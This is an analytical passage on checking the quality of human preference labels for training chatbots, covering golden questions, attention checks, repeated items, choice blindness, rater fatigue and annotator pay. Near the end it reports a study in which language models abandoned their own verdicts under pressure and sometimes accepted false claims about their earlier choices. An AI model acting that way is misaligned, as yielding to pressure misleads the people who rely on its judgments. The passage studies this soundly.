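None of these projects required perfect agreement, which would have made little sense because careful people often disagree about ordinary comparisons. Someone who agrees with Meta's team on 80% of comparisons would have only about a 23% chance of passing the 31-question test. A test like this selects for sharing the team's tastes as well as for working carefully. A buyer who wants to test only for care needs comparisons with clearer answers.

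### Finding clear comparisons with a reward model

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how to pay bonuses for good work, but it also sets out two criteria for comparisons with known answers. The answer should be nearly certain, and the comparison should have the same format as the ordinary ones so that annotators can't recognise it as a test.

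To meet both criteria cheaply, they suggest choosing from the comparisons that are already waiting for labels. An existing reward model predicts how likely people are to prefer the first response in each one. The certainty of a comparison is the distance between this prediction and 50%:

c = |P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) − ½|

The buyer sorts the comparisons by c and takes the ones at the top. Suppose three comparisons have predicted probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.20. The buyer would take the 0.97 comparison first. The 0.20 comparison comes next, with the second response as its answer, because the model predicts that 80% of people would prefer that response. The 0.55 comparison comes last.

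The commitment-level model shows how much this choice matters. The table compares an annotator who judges every comparison carefully with one who guesses on a fifth of them. The last column gives the number of similar comparisons a buyer would need to tell the two apart, with the same error rates as in the expert review calculations. These figures are not in the paper and assume the reward model's predictions are right.

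| Predicted probability | c | Answer in the key | Careful annotator matches | Annotator who guesses on a fifth matches | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.47 | first | 97% | 87.6% | about 50 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | second | 80% | 74% | about 310 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | first | 55% | 54% | about 15,000 |

Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred known-answer comparisons, partly because annotators can more easily identify a small set.

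They tested the selection method with a Skywork reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model's predictions matched over 90% of the existing labels among the 10% of comparisons where it was most confident. The match was considerably lower across all comparisons. Other reward models gave similar results. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so a match there only shows that two AI models agreed.

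A 90% match could mean that one answer in ten is wrong, which would be far too many for an answer key. Mistakes in the existing labels could also explain the mismatches. If the original annotators had guessed on a fifth of the comparisons, even a perfect key would have matched only 90% of their labels. The match rate could be the same in either case, so somebody has to look at the comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest using the reward model to find candidates and having human experts make the final selection.

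### The comparison with attention checks

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people from Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of replies to harmful or risky requests, such as one about smuggling weapons through customs, and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine comparisons were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a 50p bonus on top of the basic £1.

All the annotators saw the same nine comparisons, in random order. For 45 of them, the two test prompts ended with a sentence that identified the question as an attention check and told them to select Response 2. For the other 45, the researchers left this sentence out, so that the tests looked like all the other comparisons. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven remaining comparisons:

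| Type of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Ordinary-looking comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking comparisons are better for identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show it. The paper reports no confidence interval or significance test for the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about ten points, assuming that each person's seven answers are independent and that each group of 45 split about evenly between people who passed and people who failed. A less even split would widen the margin.

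One of the attention checks also conflicted with the task. The prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the added sentence told annotators to select Response 2. But Response 2 explained how to do it, while Response 1 advised against it. An annotator who read both replies closely but missed the added sentence could have chosen the safer reply and failed the check. If this happened often, the people who failed attention checks included some careful annotators, which would have made the gap smaller.

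Even if the difference is real, it may have more to do with skill than with effort. An annotator can pass an attention check just by reading a sentence, but to pass an ordinary-looking test they also have to judge which reply is safer. An annotator who reads everything but is bad at recognising harmful advice will pass the attention checks, fail some of the ordinary-looking tests, and make more mistakes on the other seven comparisons. The ordinary-looking tests would then predict accuracy better, which would help a buyer decide whose labels to keep, but failing one would be weaker evidence that the annotator was careless.

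The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary-looking tests made people work harder. The gaps are between people who passed and people who failed the same kind of test. An effect on effort would have to appear as a difference in overall accuracy between the two groups of 45.

### What easy comparisons leave untested

The comparisons with the most certain answers are by definition not typical. They look like the rest of the work but are easier, which is a serious weakness because an annotator can pass a test made of easy items without judging the hard ones.

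Suppose an annotator reads each pair until one response seems clearly better, and clicks at random if neither does. If half of the ordinary comparisons are close calls, this person's commitment level is 50% on ordinary work but 100% on the tests. They don't need to recognise the tests or set out to cheat. The Prolific experiment can't show how common this is, since the seven comparisons used to measure accuracy were also meant to have fairly clear answers. (They weren't all clear. In one of them, both replies explained how to shame an opponent in a political debate.)

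Annotators may also be least likely to have a real preference when a comparison is close. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. They argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI systems. An annotator could answer every difficult comparison this way and still choose the safer reply to a question about smuggling weapons.

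A buyer can extend the tests to moderately clear comparisons, such as the one with a predicted probability of 0.20. No single answer to these is a mistake, but a careful annotator should agree with the majority about 80% of the time over a few hundred of them. That many tests would take up a large part of most annotators' work, and the buyer would need to know that the true figure is 80% rather than, say, 75%. Known answers don't help with comparisons that are close.

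### When the key favours a shortcut

Reward models have biases, and a buyer who uses one to choose the tests may copy those biases into the answer key. Zeng and colleagues tested a reward model trained on human preferences on LLMBar. It chose the correct response in 70% of the comparisons they had adapted from existing datasets, but in only 38% of those they had designed to be misleading, where random guessing would get 50%. The misleading comparisons were unusually difficult, since ChatGPT usually got them wrong, and the reward model dates from 2023. Newer ones may do much better, but a model can still score an attractive response above a correct one, and its confidence alone doesn't show when this has happened.

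Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the biases that can pass from preference data to the trained model. If a reward model gives too much credit for length, many of its most confident predictions will be for pairs in which one response is much longer. If the longer response is the correct answer to 85% of the known-answer comparisons, an annotator who always picks the longer one has about an 83% chance of passing a test that requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20.

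Checking the comparisons one at a time won't necessarily reveal this problem, because every answer in the key could be right. The buyer has to look at the whole set and choose comparisons so that the longer response is correct about half the time. The annotator who always picks the longer one will then pass only 0.6% of the time. The same applies to other shortcuts, such as choosing the response with more headings and bullet points.

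Checking annotators against a reward model can also be circular. If buyers keep the annotators who agree with the current reward model and use their labels to train the next one, the new model is likely to reproduce the old one's preferences.

### When a minority view counts as failure

A careful annotator can disagree with the answer key even on comparisons that look clear to most people. Someone from another country may have a different idea of what is rude, and someone with a particular illness may find "cautious" medical advice useless. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, criticise the whole idea of a ground truth because it means treating such disagreement as technical noise.

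A few disagreements with the answer key can exclude an annotator. In the Prolific experiment, annotators earned the bonus only if they got every test right. Suppose a buyer applies this rule to 20 known-answer comparisons, and a careful annotator disagrees with the answer key on 7% of such items. This annotator's chance of passing is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%.

Someone who rejects only 1% of the answers will pass about 82% of the time. If a tenth of the annotators reject 7% and the rest reject 1%, the first group will make up only about 3% of those who pass. The remaining annotators will agree with one another more, and the buyer could easily mistake this for better quality.

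Removing annotators can change a dataset considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, without using an answer key, the majority view on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They think many of the inconsistent responses weren't real preferences, so the change may have been for the better. A buyer who excludes annotators should still check whose answers this removes.

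### Making the tests fairer

Expert screening can remove comparisons that are less clear than the reward model predicts. It works best if the reviewers have different backgrounds and the buyer keeps a comparison only if all of them accept its answer. Five members of the same research team may agree on an answer that many other people would reject.

Lowering the pass mark makes an even bigger difference. If the buyer requires 18 correct answers out of 20 instead of all 20, the annotator who rejects 7% of the key will pass 84% of the time. With a pass mark of 16, they will pass 99% of the time. But a lower mark also lets more careless people through. With a mark of 16, an annotator who guesses on half the comparisons and gets the rest right will pass 41% of the time.

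The agreement rate in LLMBar is another reason not to demand a perfect score. The two researchers disagreed on five of 80 comparisons, and at least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 3%. Someone with that error rate would have a nearly 50% chance of failing a 20-item test that required every answer to be correct.

The buyer can also accept several answers to the same comparison. Lambert describes a five-point scale on which annotators can rate either response as much better or slightly better, or call a tie. If response A is clearly safer, the buyer could accept both answers in favour of A, and perhaps a tie, and mark only a preference for B as wrong. Suppose the annotator with minority views then fails 2% of comparisons instead of 7%. Their chance of getting all 20 right rises from 23% to 67%.

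However, accepting three answers out of five makes it easier to pass by clicking at random. A random clicker will be right 60% of the time and has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20, compared with 0.6% when there are only two options. A buyer who accepts more answers should therefore set a higher pass mark.

None of these measures shows why a particular person failed. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people recruited through Prolific compared how AI agents handled private information, and had to explain every choice in writing. The researchers manually reviewed annotators with a high rate of flagged work, and removed them only if the review confirmed that the quality was low. A buyer could likewise review a person's work after a failed test before deciding whether to remove them.

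## Does asking the same question twice reveal a careless annotator?

If a comparison has no correct answer and an expert's taste may differ from the annotator's, the buyer can check whether the annotator is consistent. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to expert review. The buyer picks some comparisons at random, shows each to the same annotator twice among the ordinary work, and counts how often the two answers match. Survey designers often use a similar check.

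### How many repeats the buyer needs

The method builds on the commitment-level model, in which an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Two coin flips match half the time. Two careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's choices are. If δ is 0, a careful annotator always makes the same choice again. If it is 1, their answers match no more often than coin flips do. Weighting the careful and careless cases by η and 1 − η gives

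P(match) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.2, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer twice 90% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons does so 82% of the time. The table shows how many repeats a buyer needs to tell these two annotators apart, at the same error rates as in the expert review calculations. These sample sizes follow from the paper's formula but don't appear in the paper.

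| δ | Match if η = 0.8 | Match if η = 1 | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 90% | about 122 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 75% | about 500 |
| 0.84 | 56.4% | 58% | about 5,900 |

For an annotator who gives 1,000 labels a week, 122 repeats would add about 12% to one week's work. An expert would have to review more comparisons than that, 610 for OpenAI's early summaries or 5,900 when careful people split 70 to 30.

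Liu and colleagues show that repeats are more informative than an expert's opinion if 1 − δ is larger than c, which measures how much the expert's choices reveal. This means careful annotators must agree with themselves more often than with the expert. On two real datasets, repeats worked better than even an ideal expert test over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with more close calls. But the researchers chose the values of δ for this comparison instead of measuring it. They expect δ to be "reasonably small".

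### Firm tastes or fresh draws

Suppose 70% of careful labels favour response A. This could be because seven people in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B. Each person then gives the same answer twice, so δ is 0 and 29 repeats are enough.

But perhaps everybody wavers, and each careful person has a 70% chance of choosing A every time they see the comparison. Their two answers then match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, which makes δ 0.84. The buyer needs about 5,900 repeats, exactly as many as with an expert who wavers in the same way, so asking the same person twice saves only the expert's fee.

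A dataset with one label from each annotator looks the same in both cases, so ordinary preference data can't show whether repeats will work. A δ of 0.2 is also fairly demanding, because if careful annotators do make a fresh draw each time, they must have about a 95% chance of choosing their usual favourite.

The buyer can't learn δ from the repeats either, because the match rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A match rate of 74% fits someone who guesses on 40% of the comparisons and is otherwise stable (η = 0.6, δ = 0.2), but it fits equally well someone who reads everything carefully and often changes their mind (η = 1, δ = 0.52). The buyer could give the same repeats to people known to be careful, such as its own researchers, and estimate δ from their answers. This assumes that the annotators' tastes are as stable as the researchers'.

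The formula also treats an annotator as either careful both times or careless both times. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons may well guess on different ones the second time. If so, both answers will be careful only 64% of the time, and with δ = 0.2 they will match 75.6% of the time. The formula would then give an η of 0.64, and the buyer would conclude that this person guesses on more than a third of the work.

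### How stable people's judgments are

Another name for self-consistency is intra-annotator agreement. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues for measuring it alongside agreement between annotators, and found in a systematic review that language technology research rarely reports it. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) points out that most hate speech research implicitly assumes labels are stable over time, although human judgments rarely are.

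Measuring how often annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier answers can help explain why they disagree. If annotators contradict one another but each repeats their own answers, they probably hold different views or read the instructions differently. If they also contradict themselves, the items may be ambiguous or the annotators may be careless.

Some of the disagreement between annotators arises because people's own judgments vary when they repeat a task. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) collected numerical judgments of images and repeated some of them five months later. A person's earlier and later judgments had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people.

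By contrast, *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). The first scores for some of these texts had been more than 50 points apart, so there was plenty of room to converge. Perhaps the annotators understood the task better the second time. If so, a buyer who only counted matches with their earlier scores would have penalized them for improving.

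Annotators are likely to learn during any long job that needs practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after their main work so the researchers could study how their competence developed. A changed label in that design may mean that the annotator has improved, but the formula would count the change as carelessness or instability.

None of these studies asked people which of two chatbot replies they preferred. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closer, since its annotators saw some pairs of replies again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. It reports high stability, but the annotators were rating how similar the replies were, which may be easier to do consistently than judging which one is better.

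### Consistent for the wrong reasons

Annotators can also match their earlier answers without judging anything. Liu and colleagues describe perfect memory of one's preferences as the ideal case, but people may remember only what they clicked. Suppose an annotator guesses every answer, then repeats 60% of those guesses from memory and guesses again on the rest. Their answers will match 80% of the time, and with δ = 0.2 the formula gives an η of 0.75.

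A longer gap reduces this problem, though it also leaves more time for learning and for real changes of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one and, if possible, repeating it in a different session. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For datasets that many people will rely on, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% after one or two weeks.

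Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who guesses on everything. If the buyer requires 16 matches, a coin-flipper will pass 0.6% of the time and a careful annotator with δ = 0.2 will pass 96% of the time. But someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons will still pass about 72% of the time. In a costing example by Ghafouri and colleagues, each annotator rates 2,000 items and repeats 5% of them. These 100 repeats per person are much closer to the number needed and add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

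Leaving more time before repeating a question doesn't help detect annotators who use a chatbot or follow a fixed rule. Someone who always picks the longer reply will pick the same one both times. But reversing the order of the replies catches someone who always clicks the left one, because they will pick a different reply the second time.

### When the annotator has no opinion

An annotator may also read both replies closely and have no preference. In the formula, η and δ are both 1 for this person, so their answers match half the time, like those of someone who never reads anything.

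Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but must choose something.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording can change it.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a misunderstood scale.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, although it may not be fully settled.

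The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on voters. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same policy question months apart.

Each kind of response calls for a different remedy. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions if preferences are constructed, fix the task if it produces artifacts, and train models on genuine preferences even when people disagree.

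### Changed scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves in two existing datasets with scales that run up to 100. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot in PluriHarms. The researchers took pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

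| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages seem hard to reconcile. The researchers conclude from the median of 56% that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, yet only a fifth of all the pairs were inconsistent. The median probably comes from a much larger pool described in an appendix, which contains 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent.

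The larger pool appears to match prompts without requiring the replies to match. If so, many of its "inconsistencies" may be different scores for different replies, which a careful annotator should give. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the table, only 65 had identical replies. The paper doesn't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical replies, so we can't tell from these figures how often people changed their minds about the same reply.

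The clearest evidence is 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They did the coding themselves and report no second coder. They inferred the causes largely from the content. If they couldn't imagine a reason to prefer one greeting to another, they called the changed score a non-attitude, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category.

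Carelessness could explain many of these cases just as well. The researchers respond that people who pass attention checks are sometimes inconsistent too, but someone can pass those checks and still move a slider without thinking. The 44 cases show that people sometimes give the same reply very different scores, but they don't show why.

The PluriHarms analysis used seven pairs of differently worded requests. The researchers considered the two requests equivalent in three of these pairs, and 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

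That is a striking contradiction if the person understood both requests. But the second version also scored 15 points lower on average, so the wording affected many people in the same direction. Some may have read the second version as a question about getting more electricity from a power station. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be worse, and the researchers expected annotators to give it the higher score. The 36% in the table includes every difference of at least 15 points, even those in the expected direction. Based on the definitions and percentages in an appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the expected direction. In the three equivalent pairs alone, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

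### What the 18.6% measures

The finding that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts doesn't come from repeated items. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues had language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated, for each annotator and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the annotator's ratings

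A low ratio means the annotator gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. This is a questionable sign of consistency, because a theme can include both mild and terrible requests.

Annotators automatically look consistent if they give 100 to everything in the harmful themes, though not if they score everything near 100, since the formula divides by their own overall spread. Suppose there are ten requests on a harmful theme and ten innocent ones. A strict annotator gives 100 to all ten harmful requests and 0 to the rest. A more permissive one gives 100 to the worst five and 0 to everything else. Both apply a fixed rule and would give the same scores if asked again. Yet the strict annotator has an inconsistency ratio of 0, while the permissive one has a ratio above 1, which counts as worse than random under this method.

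This could explain part of the paper's main result on harm. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. When the researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher. They conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but they didn't test whether the top of the scale produced the pattern.

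To see how this affected majority labels, they repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 requests, compared with 11 for the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how 17 requests become 18.6%. Drawing from a random half would also change some close decisions, but the appendix gives no figure for this. The choice of annotators therefore affects harm labels, but this is weak evidence that the people removed had no real preferences.

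### People who miss a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators' awareness of their own choices more directly. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's preference data. After some choices, a new page showed them one reply, labeled as their selection, and they were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

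Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none of their four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then, after the swap, praised the other reply for its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The experiment tests whether people notice a substitution, not whether they would make the same choice again. An annotator could miss every swap and still choose the same reply each time they saw the pair. The reasons people gave suggest that some preferences persisted. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written reason matched the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21% it matched the swapped reply, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell. Language models classified the reasons, and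 the results were then checked manually.

Some participants may have noticed a swap and not bothered to report it. When their answers to a later questionnaire are included, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also made the swaps hard to notice, since it showed only one reply and no label from the earlier screen. Wu argues that unreported awareness makes no practical difference because the dataset would contain the same wrong label. But ordinary annotation software doesn't swap people's answers, so the original choice would normally be recorded. Wu leaves the stability of repeated preferences for future work.

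Wu cites earlier research in which people who received false feedback about their choices of faces later tended to make choices that matched it. A buyer who repeats an item should therefore not show annotators their first answer, or discuss it with them, before they answer it again.

Language models had a similar weakness in some conditions. Wu asked 15 models to choose a reply and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier answer and check the claim against it. When that answer contained a choice but no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every false claim.

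Pressure had a much larger effect. When the researcher correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often. A buyer who asks an AI monitor to reconsider a verdict should still avoid suggesting which answer is right.

### When the annotator's state changes

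People's preferences may also change with their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress or distress could shift what annotators reward. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each reply's score also depends on the annotator's state.

The reward model then learns from labels averaged over all the states people worked in. Suppose rested annotators are evenly split between a plain reply and a comforting one, but exhausted annotators prefer the comforting reply 73% of the time. If half the labels come from exhausted people, the comforting reply will win about 62% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct this. Agreement between annotators may not reveal it either, because the preferences of colleagues with the same workload may shift in the same way.

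Repeating a question on the same tiring afternoon would also miss it. The buyer would have to spread the repeats across shifts and days, and record when each label was made.

This is only a hypothesis so far. The paper sets out predictions and a plan for auditing public models, and says that some of them can be tested only with companies' private data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot replies.

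### What repetition can separate

The table shows how often different annotators would match their earlier answers on a set of close calls, if they remembered nothing.

| Annotator | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on everything | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully but has no preference | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully, with a 70% chance of choosing A each time | 58% | 58% |
| Reads carefully and has firm tastes | 100% | 100% |
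| Always picks the longer reply | 100% | 100% |
| Misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the first reply | 100% | 0% |

Repeating a question can distinguish annotators with firm preferences from those who are guessing, and reversing the order of the options identifies those who choose by position. The buyer needs other evidence to tell a guesser from someone who has no preference, or a thoughtful annotator from one who follows a simple rule.

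If annotators write down their reasons, their peers can question a reason that its author would accept every time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators label how one sentence relates to another, explain their labels, and then review their own work. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own work, and to 0.69 after peer review. Some of that rise is automatic, because deleting labels that other people reject leaves fewer disagreements.

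Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalising people who use it. An annotator without a preference can then say so instead of choosing a label at random. Careless annotators can use the option too, so the buyer should check whether people who choose it also do so on easy comparisons.

If a comparison has a clear answer, the buyer learns more by checking the annotator's choice against it than by asking twice. Suppose a careful annotator has a 95% chance of choosing the better reply each time. Distinguishing η = 0.8 from η = 1 then takes about 70 known-answer comparisons, but about 116 repeats, because chance can affect either of the two answers.

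Asking twice is more useful on comparisons without a known answer, provided that the buyer also has results from clear ones. An annotator who repeats their first answer only half the time on both kinds is probably guessing. One who nearly always does so on clear comparisons but only half the time on close calls may be careful and undecided, or may stop reading when the choice is difficult. Asking a third time wouldn't show which explanation is right.

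## What should follow a failed check, and does the trained model improve?

After a failed check, the buyer has to decide what to do about both the annotator and the labels, and the right choice depends on what went wrong. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues briefly mention the usual options of retraining annotators, updating the guidelines, relabeling the items or filtering out bad data. A buyer can also give the annotator's labels less weight, change the pay or stop working with that person.

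| Likely cause | Typical evidence | What to do about the annotator | What to do about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes on easy items of every kind | Warn them, then change the pay | Reweight or relabel |
| Lack of skill | Mistakes mostly in one subject or class | Train them or give them other work | Relabel that subject |
| Unclear instructions | Many people make the same mistake | Rewrite the instructions for everyone | Relabel all affected items |
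| Fraud | Copied answers or several accounts | Remove them once a person has reviewed the evidence | Discard and relabel |
| A different opinion | Stable choices with sensible reasons | Nothing, unless the project has a rubric | Keep |
| A wrong answer key | Good annotators fail the same item | Restore their pay and access to work | Correct the key and mark everyone again |

Comparing annotators helps identify the cause of a failed check. If one of 60 annotators labels statues as human faces, training that person may be enough. If 25 do, adding a sentence to the instructions is cheaper and fairer. But the earlier labels were made under different instructions, so the buyer has to relabel the older pictures of statues.

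Carelessness and lack of skill are harder to tell apart. The buyer can give the annotator new items of the same kind and say that they are a test. If the annotator now does well, they probably weren't trying before, and training won't help much. If they still do badly, they need training or different work.

Removing annotators makes sense for fraud but is often a poor response to a low score. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of 227 annotators on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.65, and most of the people below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a buyer who removed that group would mainly be removing people whose reliability was still uncertain.

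Removing a few people also won't help much if inconsistency is as widespread as Ghafouri and colleagues conclude, though their evidence for this is weak. Another drawback is that removal can change the majority view, as it did for 18.6% of prompts in their analysis of harm ratings.

### Discarding, relabelling or reweighting

Suppose an annotator has labelled 1,000 comparisons with clear answers and guessed on a fifth of them, so about 100 labels are wrong. Discarding everything loses 900 correct labels, and relabelling everything means paying for 1,000 new labels to fix 100. If an AI monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct labels, the buyer can fix 80 errors by relabelling only the 125 flagged comparisons.

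This doesn't work on close calls, where nobody can tell which labels were guesses, so reweighting is better. Under the commitment-level model, a label on a nearly even comparison carries about η² times as much information as a fully careful one. A thousand labels from someone with η = 0.8 are worth about 640 careful labels, and a thousand from someone with η = 0.5 are worth about 250. To use that information properly, the buyer has to estimate η and account for it in training.

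### Appeals against a wrong answer key

Training, warnings and pay cuts are pointless when the annotator was right and the answer key was wrong. Even a couple of mistakes in the key can make good annotators much more likely to fail, so buyers who use test results to decide pay or access to work should let annotators appeal.

To appeal, annotators need to see the item, their own answer and the buyer's answer. Once a hidden test item has been shown this way, the buyer can't safely use it again. The buyer will lose fewer items by showing people only the ones they failed, and only when the result affects their pay or work. Someone who didn't write the answer key should then judge the item without knowing which answer is the buyer's. If the appeal succeeds, the buyer should correct the key, re-mark everyone who saw the item, and pay any bonuses they missed.

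When checking a preference comparison, the reviewer should ask whether a careful person could reasonably choose the same reply as the annotator, even if the reviewer prefers the other one. If so, the comparison should not be in the answer key.

The buyer can also look for bad known-answer items before anyone complains. Suppose 12 annotators who are each right 90% of the time answer the same item. If they make mistakes independently, six or more of them will fail it only about once in 1,800 items. An item that half of them fail therefore either has a wrong recorded answer or is much harder than the rest. This check won't reveal a wrong answer that most annotators also believe.

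### Paying for effort the buyer can't see

Changing the pay is a natural response to carelessness, but the buyer can't pay for effort directly because only the annotator knows how hard they worked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the buyer first announces how pay will depend on a test. The annotator then chooses the commitment level η that best balances pay against effort.

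Liu and colleagues compare the result with an ideal case in which the buyer observes η perfectly and pays a fixed amount for the level it wants. The buyer does worse with a noisy test because a careful annotator can fail through bad luck, and annotators who dislike risk want higher average pay in return for an uncertain income. Checking more items reduces the role of luck and therefore this extra cost.

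The size of the loss depends on the form of the pay. Suppose the test has 100 known-answer comparisons that a careful annotator always gets right. One buyer pays a $50 bonus for at least 80 correct answers, and another pays 50 cents for each correct answer. This invented example shows what an annotator would earn on average:

| Share of comparisons guessed | Average score | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus | Average pay at 50 cents each |
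|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 20% | 90 | 99.9% | $49.96 | $45.00 |
| 30% | 85 | 93% | about $47 | $42.50 |
| 40% | 80 | 56% | about $28 | $40.00 |

Under the bonus scheme, guessing on a fifth of the work costs the annotator 4 cents. The annotator therefore benefits from reducing effort towards the pass mark, until the risk of losing the bonus becomes serious. Under the other scheme, each extra guess costs the same amount.

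A longer test lets annotators aim closer to the pass mark. With 400 items and a pass mark of 320, someone who guesses on 30% of the work still gets the bonus about 99.7% of the time. The buyer can raise the pass mark to get more effort, but annotators will stay only a little above it, and some will still fail through bad luck.

This is why the loss shrinks slowly under a pass-or-fail bonus. For a large number n of checked items, the loss is proportional to 1/√(n log n). With pay that rises steadily with the score, it is proportional to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other scheme can shrink the loss faster. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the loss to about 44% of what it was with a bonus, and to 25% with steadily rising pay. These rates don't show which scheme loses less when few items are checked.

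*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by an overlapping group of researchers, extends the bonus result to a much wider class of tests, including some for people who write replies instead of comparing them. Liu and colleagues explain that the risk of an unlucky failure falls much more slowly than exponentially as the test gets longer, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. The risk would fall exponentially if their effort were fixed safely above the pass mark.

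A more informative check also reduces the loss. With steadily rising pay, the loss is inversely proportional to nI, where

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Here η is the commitment level the buyer wants, and c measures how much each check reveals, which is 1 − δ for repeated questions. At η = 0.9, I is about 1.33 for repeats with δ = 0.2, but only 0.026 for expert review of comparisons on which careful people split 70 to 30. The expert would have to review about 51 comparisons for each repeated question to reduce the loss to the same level.

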